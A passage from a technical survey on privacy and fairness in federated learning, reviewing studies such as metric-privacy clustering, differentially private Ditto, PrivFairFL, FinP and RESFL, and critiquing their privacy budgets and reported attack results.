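of the parameter. With w = 1 this is 0.08%, and with w = 10 it is 0.68%. As w grows, it approaches 4%, the share the record would have if the model trained on the 25 records alone. Extra weight therefore removes the dilution that protected the group. But real models can respond in other ways, and Suleymanov and colleagues found that reweighting often lowered the risk for minorities. They think the weights gave these groups a better model, which fitted new records better too.

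### Can fairness make the risk equal?

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that when a fair model treats two groups alike, only some attackers are guaranteed to do equally well against both. They measure a group's vulnerability by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the attack accuracy minus 1, and compare it between groups.

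Consider the best possible attacker who knows each person's group and sees one feature of the model's behaviour, such as its output score. The vulnerability of a group is then the distance between two distributions, the scores of its training records and the scores of its new records. (Distance here means total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.) Suppose a fairness constraint keeps the distributions for women and men within a distance a of each other on the training data, and the gap on new data differs from this by at most b, so it is at most a + b. Moving from women's training scores to women's new scores by way of the men's scores adds at most a at one end and a + b at the other. The vulnerabilities of women and men therefore differ by at most

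a + (a + b) = 2a + b

This limit does not apply to an attacker who uses a different feature, such as the loss. A model that gives women and men the same distribution of risk scores can still have different losses for them, because the loss also depends on who actually fell ill. The limit also covers only the difference between groups, so a model could expose both groups badly and still satisfy it.

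In tests on artificial data, fairness constraints cut the difference in vulnerability between groups to about a third of its size when the attacker used the loss. On real hospital records from Texas, however, a simple linear classifier showed no significant difference between racial groups, while the version with demographic parity did. Overall vulnerability was tiny in both cases, at 1.4% and 1.2%, which corresponds to attack accuracies below 51%. The evidence for a difference is also weak, because the p-value of 0.008 was just under the 0.01 cut-off and this was one of 16 such tests.

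Kulynych and colleagues also found a flaw in Chang and Shokri's attack method. When they ran it on a model that ignored its training data, the attack reported 4% vulnerability for the 50-record subgroup, though the true value was zero. An attack that picks its threshold after seeing which records are members will usually find one that separates a few dozen records by chance, and this is easier with fewer records. The bias should cancel out in Chang and Shokri's main comparison, between a fair and a plain model on the same subgroup, but it would distort an audit that used the attack to compare a small hospital with a large one.

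### Two versions of a model in a federation

Experiments on federated models support parts of this argument. The minority's cluster model was easier to attack than the majority's, clients with fewer records were more exposed to attribute inference, and Guo and colleagues extracted more text by comparing consecutive global models. None of these experiments varied how fair the model was, so the effect of a fairness constraint on a federated model's leakage has to be extrapolated from studies of centrally trained models.

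*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* names collaborative training as one way for an attacker to see a model from both before and after a fairness intervention, but does not test it. Getting both versions would be easier in federated learning than through a public service. Suppose a federation trains with federated averaging, finds that some clients get poor results, and retrains with q-FFL. Every client that took part in both runs would have complete copies of the two models and could query them without limit. The operator couldn't withhold the older version or round its scores, because the clients would already have it. Each additional value of q the operator tried would give participating clients another version.

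With Ditto, the two versions are the global model and one client's personal model. Another hospital has the global model and might be able to query the personal one. If the personal model is much more confident than the global model on a record, that record may come from the client's training data. But the client's new patients would probably also get more confident predictions, as new photographs of a client's own breeds did in the prompt-tuning study.

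FairFed sends out a new global model every round while adjusting its weights to reduce the fairness gap. Consecutive models therefore differ in fairness, but they also differ because of the extra training, which probably has the larger effect in early rounds. The two-model attack might work less well on these models than on a finished model and its finished replacement.

### Small clients and small groups

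Chang and Shokri's mechanism depends on how many records the fairness constraint covers, and in a federation that number can be very small. In FairFed, each client first corrects for bias on its own data. At the Honduran site with 283 patients, if a tenth belonged to a minority group and a fifth of those had the outcome in question, about six records would represent that subgroup. Each would move the subgroup's error rate by about 17 points, so a strict local constraint could push the model to fit nearly every one. The server's operator would receive the resulting update before averaging diluted it, unless the federation used secure aggregation.

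A constraint on the totals over all sites would be easier to satisfy, because patients at other hospitals would also count towards the same subgroup. The model could then learn what these patients have in common. How well that protects any one site depends on how similar the patients are across sites, and if the sites are very different, there may be no shared pattern to learn.

In client fairness, clients replace demographic groups, and q-FFL's extra weight corresponds to w in the one-parameter example. When a personal model is trained only on one client's data, other clients' data does not dilute that client's influence, so extra weight would not increase the model's exposure.

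Post-processing lowered the risk in both studies of centralised training that tested it, but it would offer less protection in a federation. It lowers the risk by changing the answers an attacker sees. An outsider querying a hospital's finished service would see only the adjusted answers, but other clients and the server's operator have the unadjusted model and can attack that instead.

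## Adding formal privacy noise to fair personalised methods

Clients can protect themselves against outsiders, other clients and the server's operator by adding noise before they send anything. Galli, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning*, added such noise to clustered personalisation and measured how evenly the models treated two groups. They started from IFCA, the clustering algorithm whose minority models leaked most in the membership tests.

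### Privacy that depends on distance

If clients add the noise themselves and want to hide everything about their data, ordinary differential privacy has to make any two clients' messages hard to tell apart, however different the clients are. Clustering needs the opposite, because the server must tell the groups apart. Metric privacy is a compromise. A randomised procedure R satisfies it if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ and any set S of possible outputs,

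Pr[R(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x₁, x₂)) · Pr[R(x₂) ∈ S]

where d is a distance and ε is now the privacy cost per unit of distance. Researchers have mostly used it for locations. Suppose a phone reports a noisy position with ε = 1 per kilometre. Any given report is then at most 2.7 times as likely from one place as from another place a kilometre away, but it can be 22,000 times as likely as from a place ten kilometres away. A restaurant app learns which part of town the user is in, but not which building.

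In Galli and colleagues' method, the points are models instead of places, and d is the straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. Clients with similar data train similar models, so the noise makes those clients hard to tell apart, while clients from different groups remain distinguishable.

Each round starts as in IFCA, but after training its chosen model, the client adds noise to all the parameters and returns them without its cluster number or record count. The server sorts the returned models into clusters with k-means, which assigns each model to the nearest cluster centre, and averages each cluster.

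Clients therefore no longer announce their cluster, but the operator can still work it out. The sorting succeeds only if the noisy changes to a model are small compared with the distances between the cluster models, and changes that small reveal which cluster each client belongs to. The privacy definition permits this because the privacy loss it allows grows with distance. If two cluster models are ten times as far apart as two typical clients in the same cluster, the privacy loss from telling the clusters apart is ten times as high.

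### A rule that depends on the number of parameters

Each client sets its own noise level. If training has moved the model by a distance ‖δ‖, the client uses

ε = n / (ν · ‖δ‖)

where n is the number of parameters and ν is the noise multiplier. The noise points in a random direction and has an average length of n/ε, which equals ν · ‖δ‖. With ν = 5, it is on average five times as long as the change it hides. Two models at a distance of ‖δ‖ then have a privacy cost of ε · ‖δ‖ = n/ν, which is the budget for one round. Budgets add up over the rounds in which a client takes part.

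Galli and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of hospital charges, with 2,947 healthcare providers as clients. The model had only 11 parameters and predicted the average payment for one of four common conditions from the condition and the provider's location. They also trained a much larger network to recognise handwritten characters from FEMNIST. The table shows the hospital budgets with five cluster models, and the larger network's accuracy at the same noise multipliers:

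| ν | Hospital budget per round | Median total budget | Highest total budget | Accuracy on characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 418.0 | 1,342.0 | 83.4% |
| 1 | 11 | 40.7 | 127.6 | 83.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 36.7 | 83.5% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 22.0 | 81.2% |

At ν = 5, the budget for a single round is 2.2, which is meaningful but loose because it allows a factor of about 9 (e^2.2). The median client's total budget of 5.9 allows a factor of about 365. The client with the highest total took part in about ten rounds, and its budget of 22 allows a factor of more than three billion. So even the small model usefully protects only clients that rarely take part.

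The rule gives the character network no protection. Galli and colleagues report that the network has 206,590 parameters, which makes the budget at ν = 5 about 41,000 per round. The true budget is probably about 241,000, because an earlier version of the study, *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (Galli, Biswas and colleagues, 2022), gives 1,206,590 parameters, and the layer sizes it lists also add up to more than a million. The researchers acknowledge that budgets this large guarantee nothing in theory. Even at the smaller size, a budget of 2.2 per round would require noise about 94,000 times as long as the update.

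The huge budget here reflects weak protection, not overly pessimistic mathematics. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two candidate models, a distance ‖δ‖ apart, a client started from before adding noise. Only noise along the line between the two models can confuse the attacker. Because the noise spreads over all n dimensions, its typical size along that line is about ν · ‖δ‖ / √n. For the hospital model at ν = 5, this is 1.6 times the distance between the candidates, so the attacker is often wrong. For the network with 206,590 parameters, it is about a ninetieth of the distance, so the attacker is almost always right.

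The rule has another weakness, which affects small models too. The proof of metric privacy assumes that everyone uses the same ε, but here each client computes ε from its own private update, so a client whose model barely moved adds very little noise. The operator knows which models it sent out, so it can measure how far each returned model has moved and estimate the length of the client's update. The length of the noise varies by about 30% with 11 parameters, which blurs the estimate, but by only a fraction of a percent with hundreds of thousands. The budget n/ν therefore isn't a strict guarantee, even for the hospitals. Scaling noise to the real data caused a similar problem for bias scores.

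### One attack, under conditions that favour the attacker

Since the theory could not guarantee privacy for the character network, Galli and colleagues tested it with gradient inversion. To make the attack as easy as they could, they trained the client on one picture for one step and replaced the network's activation functions with smooth ones that suit the attack. The attacker recovered the whole picture at ν = 0.001 and parts of it up to ν = 0.1. The attack failed from ν = 1 upwards.

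The network's accuracy barely changed at that level, from 83.2% without noise to 83.5% with ν = 3. It fell clearly only with ν = 10 (69.2%) and ν = 15 (56.1%). Noise from many clients partly cancels in the average, which would explain why the model can tolerate noise several times as large as each update.

This is good evidence that the noise protects against gradient inversion, which has to recover a whole picture from a badly distorted gradient. Membership inference needs much less information, and Galli and colleagues did not test it. Suppose adding one picture to a client's data shifts its update by 1% of the update's length. With 206,590 parameters and ν = 5, that shift is about 0.9 times the typical size of the noise in the same direction. An attacker who knew the client's other pictures could then tell members from non-members with an AUC of about 0.74 after one round, and would do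 better after several. This calculation assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, but it shows that noise can prevent gradient inversion without hiding which pictures a client trained on.

Metric privacy also protects records unequally. The privacy loss from including a record grows with the distance it moves the client's model, so an ordinary record that hardly changes the model gets strong protection, and an unusual record that changes it a lot gets less. The best membership attacks are also most reliable at identifying unusual records.

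### Fairer models whose fairness shrinks with noise

To measure group fairness, Galli and colleagues created groups whose correct answers contradict each other. Their artificial loan dataset had 800 majority clients and 200 minority clients, with ten records each. People in the majority were labelled "approved" if their score was high, while people in the minority were labelled "approved" if it was low. On FEMNIST, the majority was 1,736 users with upright characters, and the minority was 382 users with characters rotated by 90 degrees. The model had to answer "1" for even-numbered categories in the majority and for odd-numbered categories in the minority.

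Galli and colleagues compared a single model for everyone with two cluster models, at noise multipliers of 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The cluster models had smaller gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds at every noise level, on both the artificial data and FEMNIST. They also report that the cluster models with the most noise were fairer than a single model trained without privacy protection. More noise widened the gaps, clearly on the artificial data but only slightly on FEMNIST.

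These tests strongly favour personalisation. Every client belongs entirely to one group, and a single model learns mostly from the majority, whose rule is wrong for the minority. Giving each group its own model is almost guaranteed to solve this problem. In a real federation, most hospitals treat both women and men, so a cluster of hospitals would not correspond to a gender. When clusters do match a sensitive group, the operator can infer a client's group from its cluster, so the tests that show the greatest gain in fairness are also the ones in which a client's group is easiest to infer.

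### Why noise costs small groups more

Galli and colleagues suggest that noise reduces the minority's influence on the model. Part of the reason is that averaging over fewer clients cancels less noise. If every client adds equally strong noise, the average over a cluster of 20 clients carries twice as much noise as the average over a cluster of 80. The difference is larger when the server adds the noise, as in Yang and colleagues' method.

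Ordinary differential privacy also caps the length of each update, and the cap affects people with unusual data most. Suppose 80 majority clients send updates of length 1, and 20 minority clients, whom the current model serves badly, send updates of length 4 that point in a different direction. Without a cap, each group contributes a total of 80, but a cap of 1 reduces the minority's contribution to 20. Galli and colleagues chose metric privacy partly because it needs no cap. They wanted the server to receive the minority's models without that distortion, so that it could find the cluster.

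Small institutions have the same problem when they protect single records. Hiding one patient in an average over the 283 patients at the smaller Honduran clinic takes about 48 times as much noise, relative to the total, as hiding one of 13,456 patients in Haiti.

### Ditto with noisy uploads

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, added differential privacy to Ditto, in which each client keeps a personal model tied to the global one. Galli and colleagues had already considered privacy and group fairness together in personalised federated learning, although Zhao and colleagues write that nobody had considered privacy and fairness together in that setting. Zhao and colleagues instead study client fairness, which they measure by how much the loss varies between clients.

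Clients train both models as in plain Ditto. Before a client uploads its copy of the global model, it shrinks the copy if its length exceeds a limit C and then adds Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve). It adds no noise when it trains its personal model, which minimises a rescaled version of Ditto's formula:

(1 − λ/2) · Fₙ(ϖ) + (λ/2) · ‖ϖ − ω‖²

where ϖ is the personal model, ω is the global model and Fₙ is the client's loss. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and with λ = 2 it ends up with the global model. Noise reaches the personal model only through ω.

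As with personalised prompts, the guarantee therefore covers the uploads but not the personal model's answers. Zhao and colleagues ran no attack, so they did not measure how much these answers reveal.

The guarantee for the uploads also has gaps. The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = Δs · √(2qT · ln(1/δ)) / ε

where T is the number of rounds, q is the share of clients that take part in each round, and Δs is the most that one record can change the uploaded model. All clients take part in every round, so q should be 1, but the researchers set it to 1/N, where N is the number of clients. With 20 clients, each upload has about 4.5 times too little noise. The sum of all 20 uploads has the right amount, so an observer who sees only the sum gets what the formula promises. Against the operator, who receives every upload separately, a stated budget of 10 is really about 45.

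The value of Δs is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues use 2C divided by the client's number of records, which would be correct if a trained model were the average of models each trained on one record, but a neural network isn't. The limit C only ensures that swapping one record moves the model by at most 2C, which is 500 times their value for a client with 500 records. Finally, they set δ to 0.01, which would allow a procedure that published each record outright with a probability of 1%.

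### What the bounds imply

Zhao and colleagues derived a limit on how far the personal model can end up from its ideal version. Let Eₜ be the expected squared distance in round t, and let gₜ be the global model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible value. In simplified form, the two limits are

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ a · Eₜ + s + c · λ² · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ ≤ r · gₜ + φ · T

Here a and r are below 1 when training converges, and s and c depend mainly on the step size. The term φ contains the noise and grows with the number of parameters and with 1/ε². T appears in the noise term because the client must divide its total privacy budget over all the rounds, so more rounds mean more noise in each.

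Over a long run, the noise contributes an error proportional to λ² · T / ε². Lowering the privacy budget ε from 100 to 10 multiplies this error by 100, and lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cancels the increase. The formula also implies a best number of rounds T, because more training improves the models only until the added noise outweighs the learning. Zhao and colleagues find this T by trying possible values one by one.

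For fairness, they analyse a simpler case in which clients fit linear models whose true parameters scatter around a common centre. Noise makes the clients' losses less even, and the fairest λ shrinks as the noise grows. A single best λ exists if the limit C is small enough. To balance the three aims, they fix the privacy budget and look for the T and λ that minimise the bound on the error while satisfying the condition for the fairest λ. When there is no formula for λ, as with neural networks, they alternate between trying values of T with λ fixed and values of λ with T fixed.

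The error bound assumes a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have. It is therefore a guide to how the quantities interact, but its exact values don't carry over to the experiments.

### Little sharing under heavy noise

Zhao and colleagues tested Ditto with noise on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. For a small network on MNIST at ε = 100, the best balance came from 80 rounds and λ = 0.1. They also compared Ditto with four other personalised methods, adding noise to those too, and used λ = 0.005 for ε = 10 and λ = 0.01 for ε = 100. Ditto with noise was the most accurate and the fairest. Its smallest gain in accuracy was 9.66%, over pFedMe, and its smallest gain in fairness was 32.71%. In their conclusion, they report different overall gains, 48.16% for accuracy and 24.3% for fairness, and don't explain the difference.

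With a λ of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 2, the personal models barely use the global model. In the one-parameter example for plain Ditto, this λ would put the personal model 99.5% of the way to the client's optimal local model. The gains over the other methods may therefore come largely from ignoring a noisy global model that those methods had to use. A comparison with clients that trained alone would settle this. The researchers included such clients (λ = 0) in a separate test at ε = 10. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, sharing helped in the early rounds, but later the clients that trained alone had the best accuracy and fairness.

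As the noise on the uploads gets stronger, the best λ gets smaller and the personal model fits the client's own records, which it trains on without noise, more closely. This makes the personal model more vulnerable to a membership attack, even though the uploads are safer. Zhao and colleagues chose λ for accuracy and fairness, and neither measure would show the added risk.

### Protecting the personal model as well

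Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, showed that the best λ moves the other way if the guarantee also covers the personal model. They studied federations of a few institutions, such as hospitals, schools or banks. The guarantee covers single records rather than an institution's participation, which the law may even require a hospital to disclose. Each institution sets its own privacy budget, which its finished personal model must satisfy.

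To do this, an institution limits how far each record can pull the model and adds noise in every training step that uses its data. Nothing that anyone later does with the noisy result can weaken the guarantee. Training alone and federated averaging therefore cost the same amount of privacy, and the server doesn't have to be trustworthy. But every extra use of the data uses up more of the budget, or requires more noise for the same budget, and this makes several familiar methods expensive:

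- IFCA computes the loss of every cluster model on the client's data in each round, just to choose one. Liu and colleagues found that the cost can be prohibitive and also tested a version that chooses clusters only in the first 10% of the rounds.
- Ditto trains two models, so it uses the data at least twice as often.
- Fine-tuning after federated averaging loses the benefit of averaging, because from then on the client trains with its own noise alone.

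The recommended method keeps each institution's model close to the average of all the institutions' personal models by adding the penalty (λ/2) · ‖wₖ − w̄‖². Because each institution has only one model, the penalty causes no additional privacy loss. In tests on vehicle sensors, pupils' exam scores, motion data from smart glasses and CIFAR-10, the method did better than the alternatives over most of the range of privacy budgets. Under the strictest budgets, plain federated averaging could outperform it, because a very large λ made training hard.

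In a simplified model in which every institution estimates an average, the best setting is

λ = (1 / (n · τ²)) · (σ² + s² / n)

where n is the number of records at each institution, σ² is the variation between records, τ² is the variation between institutions and s is the strength of the privacy noise. Without noise, this is the formula from plain Ditto. With n = 100, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the best λ is 0.1. With noise of s = 20 it is 0.5, and with s = 40 it is 1.7. If there are many institutions, the share of its own data in an institution's model falls from 91% to 67% and then to 37%.

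The results are opposite because the noise is in different places. In Zhao and colleagues' version of Ditto, only the global model is noisy, so a client benefits from relying on its own clean data. In Liu and colleagues' version, the client's own model is noisy too, and averaging across many institutions partly cancels the noise. For six institutions of equal size, setting λ to 1 removes about 62% of the error that noise adds to a model trained alone, and full averaging removes 83%. Stronger privacy therefore gives hospitals a reason to share more, and sharing more makes each model depend less on any one hospital's records.

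Choosing λ also uses privacy budget, because a client finds the best value by testing candidates on its data. If it tries h values and publishes the best result, the total budget can grow almost h-fold. Choosing the number of trials at random keeps the growth much smaller. Even so, in a simple simulation, trying ten values on average could cancel out all the benefit of personalising. Zhao and colleagues' formula covers only the rounds of one training run, not their search for λ and T.

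Liu and colleagues measured accuracy in their main comparisons and did not examine whether some institutions or groups got worse models than others. Budgets that differ between institutions could cause such gaps, since an institution with a strict budget trains with more noise. In *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026) set each client's budget according to the risk that someone could re-identify the people in its data. In a simulation of ten countries' hospitals, they got lower errors this way than with one budget for all clients. Only the budgets are personalised here, and all the clients share one model. The server adds the noise, so the patients have to trust it with the exact updates.

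### Noisy counts for group fairness

Methods for group fairness had used formal privacy even earlier. *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) introduced an algorithm that trains neural networks under differential privacy while enforcing group fairness. In *PrivFairFL*, Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022) compared twelve earlier federated methods for group fairness. Two used only differential privacy, two used only cryptography to combine clients' statistics, one used both, and seven used neither. Pentyala and colleagues count FairFed among the methods with cryptography but point out that it leaves the totals exposed, the weakness that an attack on exact bias scores exploits.

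PrivFairFL is for federations of phones, in which each client belongs to one person and so has a single value of the sensitive attribute. To correct for bias, the server needs the number of records in each combination of group and outcome. Collecting each owner's gender directly would reveal private information, so the phones split their answers into random pieces. For example, a phone can turn the number 1 into 17, −25 and 9 and send one piece to each of three servers, so that no single server can rebuild it. The servers add up the pieces they receive and obtain the totals in the same split form. They also generate the noise jointly and add it before anyone sees a result. No server can recover the exact totals or the noise unless two of the three collude.

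Every record then gets a weight of

N′ / (4 · C′)

where C′ is the noisy count for its combination of group and outcome and N′ is the sum of the four noisy counts. These are invented counts for an advertising model:

| | Records | Weight without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Women who clicked | 50 | 5.00 |
| Women who didn't click | 350 | 0.71 |
| Men who clicked | 150 | 1.67 |
| Men who didn't click | 450 | 0.56 |

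Each row now contributes equally to training. The noise has an average size of 1/ε records, whatever the size of the group. At ε = 0.1 that is about ten records, an error of 2% for the men who didn't click and 20% for the women who did. If the noise lowered the count of women who clicked from 50 to 40, their weight would rise from 5.00 to about 6.25.

The noise on the counts doesn't protect the trained model, which might still leak heavily weighted records. For this reason, Pentyala and colleagues added noise at every training step for some of their models.

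PrivFairFL also has a version that corrects a trained model by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. The servers count right and wrong decisions at 1,001 possible thresholds and add noise to every count. As Pentyala and colleagues describe it, the noise at each threshold is set using the full privacy budget ε. But every record is counted at all 1,001 thresholds, so if the budgets are added up in the usual way, the total could be as high as 1,001 · ε.

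Of the two versions, reweighting worked better on the advertising data, which were very unbalanced, and separate thresholds worked better on the film ratings, which were nearly balanced. Reweighting also did better than an older method in which each client adds noise to its own sensitive attribute. The privacy noise made the models less biased in some tests and made existing bias worse in others.

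## Spreading privacy risk evenly across clients: FinP and RESFL

Adding noise limits what an attacker can learn, but the attacker may still learn much more about one client than about another. People use the word "fairness" for two different questions, whether a fair model leaks and whether the leakage falls evenly across clients. Chang and Shokri addressed the first by making a model's errors similar across groups and then measuring how much it leaked. *FinP* addresses the second by comparing leakage from client to client. *RESFL* aims for a model that is both fair to demographic groups and hard to attack, but reports only average leakage.

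### Even risk and low risk

Suppose three hospitals train a model together, and an attacker runs membership inference against each of them. These attack accuracies are invented, and 50% is chance:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52% | 52% | 82% | 62% | 30 points |
| Equal exposure | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0 points |
| Worst case lowered | 52% | 52% | 64% | 56% | 12 points |

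Under plain training, average leakage looks low, but nearly all the leakage falls on hospital C. Equal exposure closes the gap between hospitals, mostly by making A and B much easier to attack. Lowering the worst case leaves a gap of 12 points, but it makes C much safer and leaves A and B no worse off. Ranking the methods by the gap alone would put equal exposure first, so a useful report also needs to include the figure for the most exposed client.

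Privacy risk may already be fairly even across clients in some federations. In *PQFed* (2025), membership attacks were about equally strong against every client on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, especially at privacy budgets of 10 or less. We would expect this if the noise pushes the attacks' success towards chance for every client.

### Source inference as a measure of exposure

FinP measures exposure with source inference, in which the server's operator has a training record and tries to name the client that held it. Hu and colleagues introduced the attack in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021). They assumed that training is partly random and favours parameters with a low loss. The probability that record z came from client k is then roughly

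σ( (ℓ̄(z) − ℓₖ(z)) / γ + ln(λ / (1 − λ)) )

where ℓₖ(z) is the loss of client k's model on the record, ℓ̄(z) is the typical loss of models that never trained on it, γ sets how random the training is, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The starting probability λ is 1/K for K clients. With ten clients it is 10%. If other models typically have a loss of 2.3 on the record, client k's model has a loss of 0.1 and γ is 1, the probability rises to 50%. If the losses are equal, it stays at 10%.

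A client's loss on a record can stand out because its model has memorised that record or because its data are unlike the other clients' data. Hu and colleagues tested both with ten clients on CIFAR-10. When the clients' data were almost identical, the attack was right 16.6% of the time after one local pass over the data per round and 51.1% after ten. Memorisation must explain most of that rise, since the clients' data hardly differed. When the data were very uneven, the attack was right 56.8% of the time after only one pass. Much of that accuracy probably reflects the kind of data each client held. For example, a client that holds most of the deer pictures will have a low loss on any deer picture, including one that nobody trained on.

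FinP defines a client's exposure as the share of its records that the attack traces back to it, so an attacker who always answers "hospital C" traces 100% of C's records and none of the others', without learning anything. Similarly, the attack names a client too often if that client's model has low losses on everyone's records. To tell this apart from real leakage, the developers would also need to count how often the guess "hospital C" is right.

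They measure unevenness by the gap between the most and least exposed clients, and by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the clients' exposures divided by their mean.

### What the server and the clients change

FinP rests on the idea that an overfitted model sits in a narrow valley, where small changes to its parameters raise the loss sharply. A round works like this:

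1. Each client trains and then estimates how sharply its loss curves around its new parameters, both in the steepest direction and in total over all directions.
2. The client sends these two numbers to the server along with its model.
3. The server compares each client's numbers with everyone else's and gives client k a risk rank ρₖ between 0 and 1.
4. The server averages the models, giving client k a weight proportional to 1 − ρₖ.
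5. The server sends ρₖ back, and the client uses it in the next round.

If Δₖ is the average absolute difference between client k's steepest curvature and the other clients', and Hₖ is the same for total curvature, the rank is

ρₖ = ½ · (Δₖ / max Δ + Hₖ / max H)

In the next round, client k minimises

Fₖ + β · ρₖ · ‖Jₖ‖

where Fₖ is its usual loss and ‖Jₖ‖ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to small changes in the input. A model that reacts gently finds it harder to memorise single records. Clients with a higher rank train under a stronger penalty, and β sets its overall strength. The estimates are cheap, and finding the steepest curvature of a small network took 1.82 seconds per client.

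The rank is flawed because it measures how unusual a client is rather than how much it overfits. Suppose three clients have curvatures of 1, 5 and 6 on both measures. Their average differences from the others are 4.5, 2.5 and 3, so their ranks are 1, 0.56 and 0.67. The first client overfits least but gets the strongest penalty. It also gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so its update doesn't affect the global model in that round. The same happens to any client that ranks highest on both measures. This should be common, since the developers found that the two measures rank clients almost identically.

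Changing the weights also does little against the attacker FinP is meant to stop, the operator, who receives every client's model before averaging. The weights only change the model that clients start from in the next round. If that model leaves out an unusual client, the other clients' models will probably fit that client's records worse, which makes the records easier to trace. In the activity-recognition test, using the new weights without the training penalty widened the gap between clients from 48 to 55 points.

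### Did the risk become more even?

*FinP*'s developers used three datasets. In the activity-recognition data, 30 volunteers wore a phone at the waist while they walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood or lay down, and each volunteer was a client. The CIFAR-10 photographs were split unevenly among ten clients, and the FEMNIST characters came from ten writers. The table compares federated averaging with FinP:

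| Test | Model accuracy | Average attack accuracy | Gap between clients | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 77.0% → 76.1% | 19.3% → 19.3% | 48 → 48 points | 0.94 → 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 76.5% → 78.5% | 30.9% → 10.1% | 33 → 12 points | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, small network (β = 0.3) | 62.4% → 64.1% | 40.9% → 34.1% | 29 → 38 points | 0.23 → 0.34 |
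| FEMNIST (β = 0.5) | 65.0% → 64.2% | 39.3% → 37.0% | 40 → 37 points | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| FEMNIST (β = 1) | 65.0% → 60.1% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 40 → 41 points | 0.31 → 0.41 |

The large network gave by far the best result, and it came from lowering everyone's exposure. Since the gap was 33 points, the attack must have traced at least 33% of the most exposed client's records before FinP. Afterwards it traced at most about 22%, because the least exposed client can't be above the average of 10.1%. The exposures were no more even relative to their average. (The developers' headline figure, a 57% cut in the gap, starts from 28 points, but their table gives 33.)

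An average attack accuracy of 10.1% is almost exactly chance for ten clients. This is surprising because the clients' data still differed, which alone should help the attacker. The developers don't explain why the same defence left attack accuracy above 30% on the small network. This run also used a slower version of the server's weighting, based on how far each client's update lies from the average update.

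On the small network, FinP reduced the average client's privacy risk but widened the gap between the most and least exposed clients by nine points. With β = 0.5, the penalty overwhelmed training and the model ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

The activity-recognition test is the closest to the problem the developers describe, in which people with disabilities are easier to identify because they move unusually. The gap between clients didn't change in this test, although the developers claim a reduction. They list 22.4% as the "maximum" attack accuracy for any single client before FinP. But a gap of 48 points means that at least one client was at 48% or more, so 22.4% is probably the highest average in any round. They don't give the figure for the most exposed client, which matters most here.

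The journal that published *FinP* lists its code and data as reproduced, so the code probably produces the reported numbers, but there are doubts about what those numbers measure.

### Is noise less fair?

The FinP paper argues that differential privacy ruins accuracy without making the risk more even. With noise, its activity-recognition model fell from 77% to about 45% accuracy at privacy budgets of both 99 and 12. If noise were the main cause, the stricter budget of 12 should have reduced accuracy more. These runs also used a different training algorithm, and the paper reports no run of that algorithm without noise.

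On FEMNIST, the weakest noise (ε = 151) lowered average attack accuracy to 29.7%, close to FinP's 30.7% at β = 1. It narrowed the gap between clients to 26 points, while FinP's remained at 41, but the model was only 50.0% accurate, compared with 60.1% under FinP. The FinP paper's evidence that noise makes risk less even is that the clients' losses moved further apart. But those losses were also much higher, and their spread relative to the average hardly changed (0.28 in both cases).

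Noise protected clients far better than FinP in a separate membership test on FEMNIST, in which the operator compared each record's gradient with the client's update. The attack was 66.6% accurate against federated averaging, 60.5% against FinP at β = 1, and 50.6%, about chance, against the weakest noise tested.

Hu and colleagues had also found that noise made the model much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 9.9%, while the success rate of source inference attacks fell from 55.8% to 19.5%.

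### How RESFL hides skin tone

RESFL studies a model that finds pedestrians for self-driving cars. Its main dataset, FACET, has 32,000 photographs showing about 50,000 people, each labelled with a skin tone on a ten-step scale. Four clients each held 8,000 photographs, with the same mix of skin tones.

RESFL adds a small classifier, called the adversary, to local training. The adversary is trained to predict a person's skin tone from the detector's features, which are the numbers the network computes from a picture. Normally, the corrections passed back from the adversary would train the detector to produce features that make skin tone easier to predict. RESFL uses a gradient reversal layer to flip the sign of these corrections, so the detector learns features that make skin tone harder to predict, even as the adversary gets better at predicting it.

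If the features carried no information about skin tone, an attacker using them would guess correctly about 10% of the time with ten equally common tones. The RESFL paper offers a proof that its training pushes the features towards this point, but the proof mistakenly treats the adversary's loss as giving an upper limit on the remaining information, when it gives a lower limit. Accurate guesses would prove that the information is there, but inaccurate guesses may only mean that the adversary is too weak to find it.

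The server then weights clients by how evenly confident their models are. For each skin tone g, a client works out the average evidence e_g behind its detections, a number the detector produces alongside its predictions. It treats 1/e_g as the model's uncertainty about that group and reports

u = (max 1/e_g − min 1/e_g) / average of 1/e_g

Each client's weight is proportional to exp(−β · u), with β = 2. Suppose one client has evidence of 20 for lighter skin and 10 for darker skin, and another has 20 and 18. The first client has a u of 0.67 and gets 25% of the weight, while the second has a u of 0.11 and gets 75%. A client with very low accuracy gets almost no weight.

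The weights therefore depend on how evenly the model performs across skin tones, not on a client's exposure to attack. The developers also don't report attack results for individual clients, so their tests can't show whether the risk was evenly spread.

### RESFL against the baselines

The detection score in this table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The fairness gap is the difference between the skin tones with the highest and lowest share of pedestrians found. The developers report membership inference twice for the same set-up, and both versions appear here:

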